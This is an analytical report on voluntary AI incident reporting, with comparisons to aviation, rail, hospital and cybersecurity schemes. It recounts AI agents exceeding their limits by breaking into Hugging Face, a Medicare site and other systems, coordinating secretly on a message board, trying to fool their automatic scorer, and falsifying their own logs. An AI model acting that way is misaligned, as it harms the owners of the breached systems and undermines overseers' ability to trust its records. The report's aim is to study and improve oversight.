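| Anthropic model and visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | By 9 October | Same notice (State Department) | By 9 October |
| Anthropic model and police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Same notice (city police) | By 9 October |

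In most of these cases, the longest part of the delay came before the company knew about the incident. Services Australia heard about the Medicare breach 84 days after it took place, and OpenAI hadn't noticed it for about 55 of those days. Anthropic took about two months to detect the police tip, and then perhaps a week or two to report it. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, as most reporting deadlines do, would have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting.

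### Who noticed first

Hugging Face was the only victim that clearly detected the intruder itself. Google heard about its case from its contractor. In the other three cases, the developer found the event in its own records, and the affected organisation apparently did not know that an AI model was involved. Services Australia took several days to confirm the weakness even after OpenAI had described it.

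This changes how much each report counts in favour of voluntary reporting. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face counts for less than it first appears to. It looks like the best of the five because it came within about a day of the alert, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had come across the address of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could expect the attack to be traced back to it sooner or later. The Medicare email was late and went to a poor address, but it counts for more because it told an agency about a break-in that the agency might never have discovered. Anthropic's reports count for more for the same reason.

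OpenAI also had several earlier chances to notice its agents' behaviour. Its technical report lists them in some detail:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, on which agents that should have been working separately were exchanging notes, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the hacking test. They linked it to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
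- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. They took it offline.
- On 6 July, OpenAI reported the weakness in that software to its maker, JFrog. It resumed the hacking tests the next day.

The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. The agents set up a new one on 8 July and had breached Hugging Face by 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signals, which is a fair reading of the company's own chronology.

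OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog within a day, following a routine that security teams have long used to tell software makers about flaws. It had no comparable routine for reporting the agents' behaviour in the same event, even inside the company. A voluntary scheme could not have collected a report of that behaviour, because the people who would have decided whether to report it hadn't recognised it.

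A similar problem probably slowed the response in Australia. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for vulnerabilities, so Services Australia's staff first checked whether the weakness was real. That was sensible, but the email also reported an intrusion that had already happened, which warranted a phone call to someone senior.

### Did one disclosure lead to another?

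Hugging Face prompted the OpenAI search that found the Medicare breach, and that search also found activity on three other Australian government sites. This activity varied in seriousness. At the Victorian health department, agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI was unsure how much of that information was meant to be accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried and failed to get past access controls, and what they downloaded seems to have been public.

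OpenAI's search for other incidents took time. In a 28 July update to its first post about the attack, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. It did mention that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. Two weeks later, its staff had documented the Medicare breach. The July statement may still be accurate, since the agents did far more damage at Hugging Face, but it would have given an Australian official no reason to worry.

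The evidence that one company's disclosure prompted the next company to look for incidents is circumstantial. Irregular told its clients about their incidents in late July, just after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic disclosed its own test incidents on 31 July, and it discovered the visa forms and the police tip in late September, around the time of the news from Australia. This order of events fits the idea, but Sabin and Hoefer don't report what prompted any of the searches.

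How much the public learned depended on which company's model was being tested. A spokesperson for Irregular told Sabin that the security problems behind the Gemini incidents had also led to similar incidents with other companies' models. Those companies therefore received much the same news from Irregular at about the same time, and no general US law specified what they had to do with it. Anthropic published within days, although it may have learned of its own cases earlier. Google waited about seven weeks and would presumably have waited longer if the *Journal* hadn't called.

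Taken together, the incidents also pointed to a shared cause in the way a single contractor, Irregular, ran its tests. A source told Axios that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular could see the connection because it worked for all of the companies. A company or regulator with only one of the reports would have had much more trouble, because each incident looked like one company's mishap when seen separately.

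### What outside investigators added

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did more than any law required and invited outsiders to investigate. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but accepted computing credits they valued at about $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR's report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

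The investigators' biggest correction was to the number of agents involved. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, an article on Hugging Face's analysis, had described two agents, one for each model. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They had divided the work among themselves. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task, because the results would help the others.

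METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI had written in July that the agents wanted the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. Many of their tasks were impossible as set. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. This matters for preventing a repeat, because removing impossible tasks might have eliminated the motive, while hiding the answers better would not have.

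The agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which companies use to reconstruct incidents. METR found successful falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it checked. All of it was on a small scale and did little damage to the evidence, but a company can no longer assume that an agent's log is complete just because the agent wasn't supposed to be able to change it.

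OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from the last week. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs. So METR did not examine why staff let the test continue in June or restarted it in July. An outsider would most want to check those decisions, but the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

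Within that scope, METR's access was good but depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and when the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back and supplied more. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the report discloses any other cuts OpenAI made that were important to its conclusions. There was so much material that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

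METR also acknowledged a conflict in investigating by invitation. It needs good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report would discourage them from letting outsiders investigate again. It said this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its findings. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version on the web forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a US plane crash.

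The public gained a lot from the arrangement, even though the objections to its terms are fair. Without METR, people would have learned about the 700 agents and their effort to deceive the scorer only from OpenAI's account, if at all.

### What the first accounts left out

In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI quickly admitted the main fact, that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. The announcement left out the date of the attack and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Three days later, neither company had disclosed the date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI discussed earlier incidents at a security conference on 5 August and set out the sequence of events in its technical report three weeks later.

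By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face, the victim, had less information, since it could see what the agents did on its servers but had none of the records of their reasoning. OpenAI had far more material to review, which explains some of the difference, but it could have given the dates of its own alerts without analysing any transcripts.

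The most serious omission was in the Medicare email. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to change them. OpenAI presumably had no such evidence when it wrote the email, but it had been investigating for about a month by then.

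Some omissions were reasonable. In its report, OpenAI referred to one affected service only as "Organization 1" because the agents had misused a customer's account there and, as far as OpenAI could tell, had not affected the service's own systems. Publishing the name would have embarrassed the organisation without teaching engineers anything.

### Is an unfinished investigation a good reason to wait?

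OpenAI said that both of its delays were because it wanted to finish investigating first. In July it promised a technical report once its review was complete. In September it said it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account at the end of its investigation. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

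This is a fairly good reason to publish a full explanation later. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack were wrong about the number of agents and probably about their motive. Dubach records that Hugging Face also had to correct its account of how long the attack had lasted. The campaign went on for about four and a half days, but the agents were inside the company's systems for only about two and a half of them. Engineers who had acted on the first version would have searched the wrong part of their logs.

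OpenAI's own record shows that an unfinished investigation is not a good reason for not telling a victim. On 20 July, when its investigation had barely begun, the company told Hugging Face what it suspected. Hugging Face helped by confirming that two of the stolen credentials matched its own case and by recognising the account that the agents had used for storage. Neither company could have established the link so quickly alone. Services Australia could have offered the same kind of help in August.

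Waiting also left the agency exposed. The weakness in the Medicare site was still there when the agency's staff confirmed it on 15 September, more than a month after OpenAI had documented it, and anyone else who found it could have used it. Even with the extra month, the report contained the mistake about credentials. Anthropic did not need an extra month to report the Philadelphia tip, though a false tip is much simpler to explain.

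The size of OpenAI's review could explain the delay before 12 August. According to Information Age, the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a company that finds dozens of suspicious events has to separate the trivial ones from the rest before it notifies anyone. This explanation is less convincing for the four weeks afterwards, when OpenAI already had the case on file. During those weeks it published its technical report on Hugging Face, including a chapter on how it would strengthen its response to incidents, but the Australian government still did not know about the case.

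Google gave the *Wall Street Journal* a different reason for not disclosing the Gemini incidents. It said they were not an example of "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing something other than what its developers intend, but a case of "mistaken identity". According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which cites The Verge, Adkins said that the model had stopped in all three instances and had "acted appropriately".

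Google has a point that an agent that stops when it recognises its mistake is much less worrying than one that carries on. A public list that didn't distinguish between the two would mislead readers, but accurate descriptions would prevent that without leaving any incidents out. Three companies had an intruder in their systems regardless of the model's mistake, and the faults in the test could have affected any developer that used a similar contractor. SAFE's draft rule about supposed simulations would have covered the Gemini incidents if it had been in force and Google had been a member.

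Google's reasoning also shows that a voluntary reporter can avoid publishing an event through the way it classifies the event. Google decided that this one belonged to a category it doesn't publish, so it didn't have to hide anything or break a promise.

### The incidents that never came out

These cases can't show what share of incidents AI companies report, because they don't include the ones companies kept private. Until mid-September, Google appeared to have had no such incident. Sabin describes it as one of the only AI companies that had not disclosed a breach of this kind, which a reader could easily have taken as a sign of better safeguards.

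There are some hints about what the companies' reports are missing. Merken and Scarcella report that by mid-September, outside researchers had identified further incidents that they attributed to agents linked to OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more cases, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against the clear intentions of developers or users. It also describes METR's proposal that companies log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Many of these cases were probably much less serious than a break-in. But they suggest that the incidents reported with names and dates are a minority, and that which ones became known depended on severity, luck and how hard each company looked.

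Companies differ in how hard they look for incidents, which distorts any comparison between them. OpenAI has two entries in the table partly because it went back through months of old records, and Anthropic detected its two itself. A developer that never searched its logs, or never kept them, would have nothing to disclose and would have the best record in a simple count.

The delays in the table probably also underestimate the typical delay, because an incident can be listed only after somebody has made it public. If a company discovered a break-in in June and had still not disclosed it in December, its delay would be longer than any of the five, but the incident would not be in the table.

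## Do voluntary reporting schemes work in other industries?

The AI incidents of 2026 are too recent to show whether reporting prevents anything. Aviation, railroads, hospitals and cybersecurity offer better evidence because they have run voluntary schemes for years, and in some cases an outsider has checked the reports against a separate count of what went wrong.

People who say that a voluntary reporting scheme "works" may mean that it receives reports, that somebody acts on them, or that less harm follows. A scheme can receive reports that nobody acts on and that don't reduce harm.

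### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

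The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, launched a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and asked the space agency NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA chose another agency because it can itself fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that this would discourage people from trusting the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA has no such powers.

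NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) set out what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes the event on a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the form within five working days. They pass reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.
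3. An analyst who spots a hazard can send an alert, without identifying details, to whoever is in a position to fix it.
4. Analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It removes anything else that could identify the people involved and later destroys the original report.
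6. The reports chosen for closer study go into a public database, and NASA publishes excerpts in CALLBACK, a monthly bulletin of lessons learned.

NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. In 2023 it warned Los Angeles International Airport about confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not think the area was in use.

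Many of the events are small. Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who criticised the draft SAFE scheme for AI, writes in CircleID that he once flew through a corner of restricted airspace by mistake. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to "remain clear", and he thought he had been cleared to enter. His mistake had no consequences, but a misunderstood clearance also led to the crash that killed the people on Flight 514.

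In return for a report, the FAA offers a limited waiver of penalties. It may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the reporter's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years.
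- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can record a violation without punishing it, so a pilot who has used the waiver once can't count on it again for five years. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA who filed a report, and not to use a report in enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But it can still pursue a violation it learns of in some other way, so the waiver is most useful to a pilot who suspects that the FAA already knows. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

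NASA had received more than 2.3 million aviation reports by April 2026 and had sent more than 8,150 alerts. It averaged about 400 reports a month early on and now typically receives more than 10,000. Not all of that growth comes from pilots deciding to trust NASA. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, estimated that airlines would forward 107,100 of about 126,000 aviation reports a year from their own internal systems, and that fewer than 19,000 would come directly from the people involved.

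Nobody knows what share of events these reports represent. The FAA warns that people should not generally use ASRS data to work out trends or how common different events are. Some people have never heard of the scheme, some groups have more reason to report than others, and severe events may be more likely to be reported. The reports can also be wrong, and NASA states in its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify or validate them. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements.

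NASA tried to measure event rates separately by surveying pilots. The survey asked how many hours and flights they had flown so that researchers could calculate the number of events per hour or per flight, as the National Academies explained. But a review concluded that the survey's data should not be used for rates or trends either, according to *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009).

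Wei and Heim cite a much better figure from aviation, an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems. But this figure is a poor guide to how often people report their own mistakes, because a bird strike tends to leave a mark on the plane, several people may know about it and the pilot is seldom to blame.

There is good evidence that people act on ASRS reports. Besides the alerts, NASA says that the reports contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. It says they also helped to develop crew resource management, a method of training crews to communicate and share decisions. It is unclear whether the scheme has reduced accidents, and NASA calls the number prevented "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training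 and air traffic control have also changed, and there is no group of pilots without ASRS to compare against.

### Railroads

Railroads have come closer to a real test of voluntary reporting. The number of accidents caused by human error had stopped falling, and the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail regulator, knew what had happened in each accident but often not why. Employees had good reason to keep quiet, because railroads disciplined them for breaking rules. Under a 1908 law, an injured worker's compensation also depends on how much the railroad was to blame, so each side had a financial reason to blame the other.

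The regulator responded with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which borrowed heavily from aviation. An employee reports a close call to a neutral third party, now NASA, which removes identifying details and sends the report to a review team at the railroad. The team, made up of managers, union representatives and the regulator's inspectors, looks for causes and recommends changes. The scheme protects employees from discipline for the events they report and the railroad from the regulator's penalties.

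Four railroads tried the scheme: the freight carriers Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, and the passenger carriers New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed each site for about five years, combining interviews, staff surveys and records of reports and repairs with the railroads' own accident data. It numbers the sites when presenting results.

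| Site | What the evaluators compared | Change in derailments | Statistically significant? | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (freight) | Human-error derailments per car moved, before and after changes began | Down 41% | Yes | Withdrew |
| 2 (passenger) | Derailments from damaged switches, in months of high and low use of C3RS | Down 30% | Yes | Stayed |
| 3 (passenger) | All derailments in rail yards, before and after C3RS began | Down 20% | No, narrowly | Stayed |
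| 4 (freight) | Human-error derailments, in areas with and without C3RS | No effect | No | Withdrew |

Site 4 shows why a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Human-error derailments in its C3RS area also fell by 41%, from 3.8 to 2.2 a year, but they fell by 39% in the areas without C3RS, so the scheme probably didn't cause the drop. Site 1's 41% fall is the most convincing result in the study because a comparison area there showed no significant change over the same period.

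The results from Site 2 are statistically weaker, but there is a clear explanation for the drop in derailments. Trains sometimes run through a track switch that is set the wrong way and damage it. Crews used to hide the damage from their managers by repairing the switch themselves, and if they did it incorrectly, the next train could derail. Once they were protected from discipline, they told their managers, who sent qualified staff to fix it. Allowing for heavier snow during the C3RS years, the evaluators estimated that the real reduction was closer to 50%. In months when nobody reported a damaged switch, derailments returned to about their old level.

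Injuries at Site 2 followed a similar pattern. They were 18% lower while the railroad was making changes that its review team expected to prevent injuries, and rose again when much of the team left and the work slowed. There was no measurable effect on injuries at the other three sites, perhaps because few of the reports there were about injuries.

Three things weaken these results somewhat. The evaluators chose different measures for different sites, partly on the advice of staff who knew where the scheme had been active, which made it easier to find an improvement somewhere. The railroads had volunteered to take part. The evaluation team came mostly from the Department of Transportation's research centre and its contractors, and one member worked for the regulator running the scheme. Still, the team reported that one site had failed and that another's improvement could have been chance,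 which makes its positive findings more credible.

The number of reports was a bad measure of success. Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per eligible employee as any other site, but it was the only one where safety didn't improve. Ranney and colleagues thought some of its employees were more interested in protection from discipline than in explaining what had happened. Its union members also didn't help carry out changes. The evaluators concluded that detailed reports are more useful than numerous ones.

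A successful reporting scheme can also look like a failure at first. At Site 1, records of minor human-error incidents, mostly damaged switches, rose from about 0.3 to 2.8 a month because employees had started telling their managers. At Site 2, where hidden damage was also revealed, the people running the scheme had to explain to colleagues that the problem wasn't getting worse.

C3RS reduced the cost of discipline at Site 3, which held 39% fewer disciplinary hearings and estimated the saving at $890,000. The drop in hearings is weak evidence that safety improved, because a scheme that protects people from discipline will lead to fewer hearings even if they keep making the same mistakes.

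Both freight railroads eventually left, including the one with the best results. Site 1 did not trust a national database run by NASA to protect its anonymity. Site 4 wanted every crew member to file a report before any of them got protection, and the national unions refused. A scheme can apparently work for its participants and still fail over confidentiality.

The scheme kept growing among passenger railroads, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 23 participants in August 2022. Later evidence on safety is less encouraging. In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) found that accident rates at participating railroads were sometimes lower than at others, but not consistently. They couldn't separate the scheme's effect from that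 of other safety measures. Only one of the railroads they studied formally tracked whether its changes had worked.

Multer and colleagues also sorted 232 of the changes that railroads had made. Administrative changes, such as a new memo or procedure, made up 43.5%, signs and other symbolic measures 27.2%, and engineering changes only 15.5%. A memo counts as acting on a report, but it would probably prevent fewer derailments than a redesigned switch.

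The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) has since published an evaluation of a pilot at one of the largest freight railroads, so freight railroads may be returning to voluntary reporting. The evaluation covers how the railroad set up its scheme and how the scheme could be improved.

### Hospitals and medicines

The clearest evidence of how much a reporting system can miss comes from hospitals, because reviewers can search patients' records for harm and then check whether the hospital knew about it. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice. In a study published in 2012, it found that hospitals had failed to identify 86% of harm events. In its 2025 study, it found 299 harm events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018, and hospitals had missed 49% of them, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's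 Hospital Review). All the patients were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

The second study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, gave hospitals credit for events they had caught through "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", so it doesn't show that staff became several times as willing to report. Voluntary reports alone may have missed more than half of the events. Staff often hadn't thought of the event as harm, or told the inspectors that reporting it was not standard practice, so hospitals were missing events that nobody was trying to hide. HHS OIG blames narrow definitions for much of this.

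Even when hospitals knew about an event, they seldom investigated it, and they made safety improvements less often still. The harm rate barely changed over ten years of hospital reporting. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts it at 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients in October 2008 and about a quarter in October 2018. That doesn't prove that reporting is useless, since the rate might have risen without it.

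Two older studies also found under-reporting. Classen and colleagues (2011) compared three ways of detecting harm in the same hospitals: voluntary reports, automated checks of administrative data and a structured review of patients' records. The record review found by far the most events and voluntary reports found the fewest. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed studies of how often people report harmful reactions to medicines and found that the great majority went unreported. A handful of reports of an unusual reaction can still be enough to justify a closer look by a drug regulator, but the regulator can't use them to work out how common the reaction is.

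Making reports compulsory doesn't necessarily fix this, because staff still can't report an event they haven't recognised. Hospitals must report certain kinds of harm to federal and state authorities, and HHS OIG found a large gap in that reporting too. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that caused a major injury and a hospital stay, according to a list of studies in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

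### Cybersecurity

In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service through which companies and government bodies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks. Participants use it to share information rather than to report incidents, so it is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange than to ASRS.

The service grew for four years and then shrank. It had 304 participants in 2020 and 105 in 2024, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The number of indicators shared fell from about 12 million in 2020 to 810,000 in 2022, then rose to more than 10 million in 2024.

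Each swing came largely from one participant. A federal agency that had been supplying about nine million indicators stopped in 2022. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and soon accounted for 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. The service had about a third as many participants in 2024 as at its peak, so the total for that year gave a false impression of recovery.

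The inspector general attributed part of the decline to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that would supply data, The Record reported in 2024. The quality of the threat information CISA shared was a problem even while the service was growing. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving it in 2019 and 2020.

Some evidence is more favourable. In a report cited by Mondaq, inspectors general judged sharing under the 2015 law behind the service to be "adequate" overall, though with significant barriers. For the 2025 review, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views on the service. Only ten replied, all private organisations, and those interviewed called the service useful and effective. Organisations that stay in a voluntary scheme and answer questions about it are probably among its more satisfied users. The review did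 not measure whether the service had prevented any attacks.

Losing one large contributor could damage the Frontier Model Forum's much smaller exchange even more. An auditor could see the decline in CISA's figures, but outsiders would not notice if a Forum member stopped contributing.

### Which schemes work, and in what sense?

| Scheme | Do reports arrive? | Does anyone act on them? | Does harm fall? |
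|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (aviation) | Yes, about 126,000 a year; share of events unknown | Yes, in documented cases | Unknowable, by NASA's account |
| C3RS (railroads) | Yes, at all four trial sites | Yes at three sites, partly at the fourth | Probably at two sites, possibly at a third, not at the fourth |
| Hospital systems | For about half of harm events, counting other surveillance | Seldom | Hardly, between 2008 and 2018 |
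| Automated Indicator Sharing (cybersecurity) | Yes, but mostly from one supplier | Some users call it useful | Not measured |

People who want a voluntary scheme for AI usually point to ASRS, which has the best record of attracting reports. C3RS is a better precedent for judging whether harm falls under such a scheme. Its results also suggest that the review team's work matters more than the reporting form, because the railroads that improved had people who read the reports, agreed on a change and got it made.

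### Would the same approach work for AI?

ASRS has many potential reporters. In February 2026 alone, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,418 from private and other general aviation pilots and 1,302 from flight attendants. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so it is hard to disguise which one filed a report. For example, removing the names from an account of AI agents that escaped a hacking test and broke into a company that hosts AI models would not have hidden OpenAI's identity for long. Railroads had a milder version of this problem. Multer and colleagues found that small railroads struggled to keep reporters' identities confidential, and Site 1 left the scheme because of concerns about its own anonymity.

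Receiving few reports is less of a handicap than it seems. Site 4 had plenty of reports and no improvement, and an AI scheme that received fifty reports a year could investigate each of them, which NASA can't do with 126,000. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers. An AI scheme could likewise accept reports from beyond the AI developers, including from engineers, testing contractors such as Irregular, cloud providers and businesses that use the models. Even with more reporters, people could still guess where a report came from, so a scheme for AI companies would do better to promise limits on how others may use a report than to promise anonymity.

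The second difference is that the reports NASA receives come from individuals, not businesses, according to its filing. A pilot mostly worries about losing a licence, which the FAA controls. An AI company also has to worry about lawsuits, customers, investors and competitors, and a regulator's waiver covers none of them.

The FAA's terms would also fit AI companies badly if a legislator copied them word for word:

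- The ten-day deadline would have ruled out OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, which it sent 29 days after its security team had documented the event.
- The five-year condition suits a pilot who makes a rare mistake. A company that runs millions of agents could use up its waiver in the first month.
- The exclusion of crimes and accidents could remove the most serious cases, such as an agent that breaks into someone else's servers, although lawyers would disagree about whether a crime had occurred when no person intended it.

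The railroads' scheme, C3RS, offers a partial answer because it protects both employees who report and their employers. An AI scheme could do the same, though its protection for companies would need different terms from a pilot's waiver. Individual AI engineers could report too, but while pilots usually report their own mistakes, an engineer who reports a model's behaviour may be exposing their employer, and would need protection from the company as well as from the government.

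Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, raised what may be the most serious objection to the comparison. Air traffic controllers and military radar operators can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not its pilot files a report, but nobody has a similar view of what happens inside an AI company. This weakens the incentive to report as well as the oversight. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace knows that a controller may have noticed, so filing a report is worth the small effort. An AI company that finds an old intrusion in its logs may reasonably expect that nobody else will ever find it. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists, which is true but doesn't give companies a reason to report incidents.

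A better reply is that outsiders sometimes detect AI incidents. Hugging Face spotted OpenAI's agents, and a cloud firewall detected Alibaba's. Outsiders miss some incidents, as the Medicare breach and the visa forms showed, but cloud providers and the owners of targeted systems could detect more, especially if AI companies made their agents' traffic easier to recognise. Another good reply comes from the railroads. Managers at Site 2 had no equivalent of radar either, and crews had been hiding damaged switches from them for years. Protecting the crews from discipline was enough to get them to report the damage. The crews also had a strong reason to want the switches repaired properly, since their colleagues would be on the next train. An AI company's staff may feel a similar duty to strangers, but a scheme probably shouldn't depend on it.

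AI systems also change faster than aircraft or railroads. NASA takes 30 to 90 days to process a C3RS report, including a compulsory 30-day wait that makes it harder to identify the reporter. An AI developer could replace or retrain the model in that time, and a lesson specific to that model might then be out of date. NASA has a faster route for urgent railroad events that takes up to five days, and an AI scheme could use something similar.

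Many lessons from AI incidents would also remain useful after the model involved had been replaced. Of the 1,556 alerts that NASA lists by subject for 2014 to 2023, fewer than a quarter concerned aircraft systems, avionics or engines. Most of the others concerned airports, procedures, navigation and other parts of the environment that any aircraft operates in. Some of the AI incidents of 2026 similarly had causes outside the model, such as a contractor's mistake in setting up a test, which could happen again with newer models.

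The last difficulty is finding out why an incident happened. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that nothing can replace knowing why a system failed or a person erred, and that the way to find out is to ask the people involved. A pilot can explain that they misheard an instruction. An AI agent can also give an explanation, but investigators can't be sure it is the real one. OpenAI and METR had the agents' records to study and still disagreed about the motive for the attack on Hugging Face.

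But a scheme can do some good before anyone has established what caused an incident. NASA sends alerts based on reports it hasn't verified and leaves the recipients to check them. At Site 2, the review team's attempts to stop trains from running through misaligned switches had no clear effect, but derailments fell because people reported the damage in time for mechanics to repair it. The equivalent for AI would be telling the owner of a compromised system soon enough to fix the vulnerability, even while the developer is still debating what its agent was trying to do.

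## What makes an incident report useful?

A report's usefulness depends on what its reader has to decide. After OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics site, Services Australia needed to know where the weakness was and whether the agent had taken any credentials. Another AI company could have learned more from how OpenAI set up the task and why nobody noticed the break-in for almost two months. Anyone judging OpenAI's conduct would have wanted to know which staff learned what, and when.

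### Working backwards from a decision

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) proposes a method for designing reporting rules. A government should first state the public policy purpose of the reports, then identify which actions and decisions the information should drive. Those actions and decisions determine the deadline and the fields on the form.

US cyber rules developed without that discipline. Healey cites the federal government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites. Of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accept another agency's form. State deadlines for reporting a large data breach range from one day to 90, though most states give companies 60 days (Healey and Dab, 2024, *Drivers of Disharmony in U.S. Cyber Regulations*). Healey expects attempts to harmonise these rules to fail until governments understand why they want the information.

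Some of the variation among reporting rules makes sense because different readers need different information. Consumers, for example, have no use for server logs. According to the Atlantic Council's *Who's afraid of the SEC*, state breach laws let consumers protect themselves against identity theft, while most federal rules inform regulators who manage risk.

Healey writes about cyber rules, many of them compulsory, but the method suits voluntary AI reporting at least as well, because volunteers can abandon the form if they see no point in a question. Wei and Heim list several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. The table below roughly combines these uses with the needs of victims and investigators. The timings are illustrative and not Healey's.

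| Purpose | Decision | Timing | Most important contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help a victim respond | Whether to close access, change passwords or warn customers | Hours, even if much is unknown | Systems and accounts affected, dates, data taken, someone to phone |
| Warn other developers | Whether to check their own tests and safeguards | Days | Set-up, the safeguard that failed, signs to look for |
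| Explain the failure | What to redesign | Weeks or months | Logs, cause, fix, evidence that the fix worked |
| Measure how common it is | Where to direct research or regulation | Regular totals | Consistent categories, number of runs or users |
| Hold someone responsible | Whether to investigate or penalise | After the emergency | Who knew what and when, preserved evidence |

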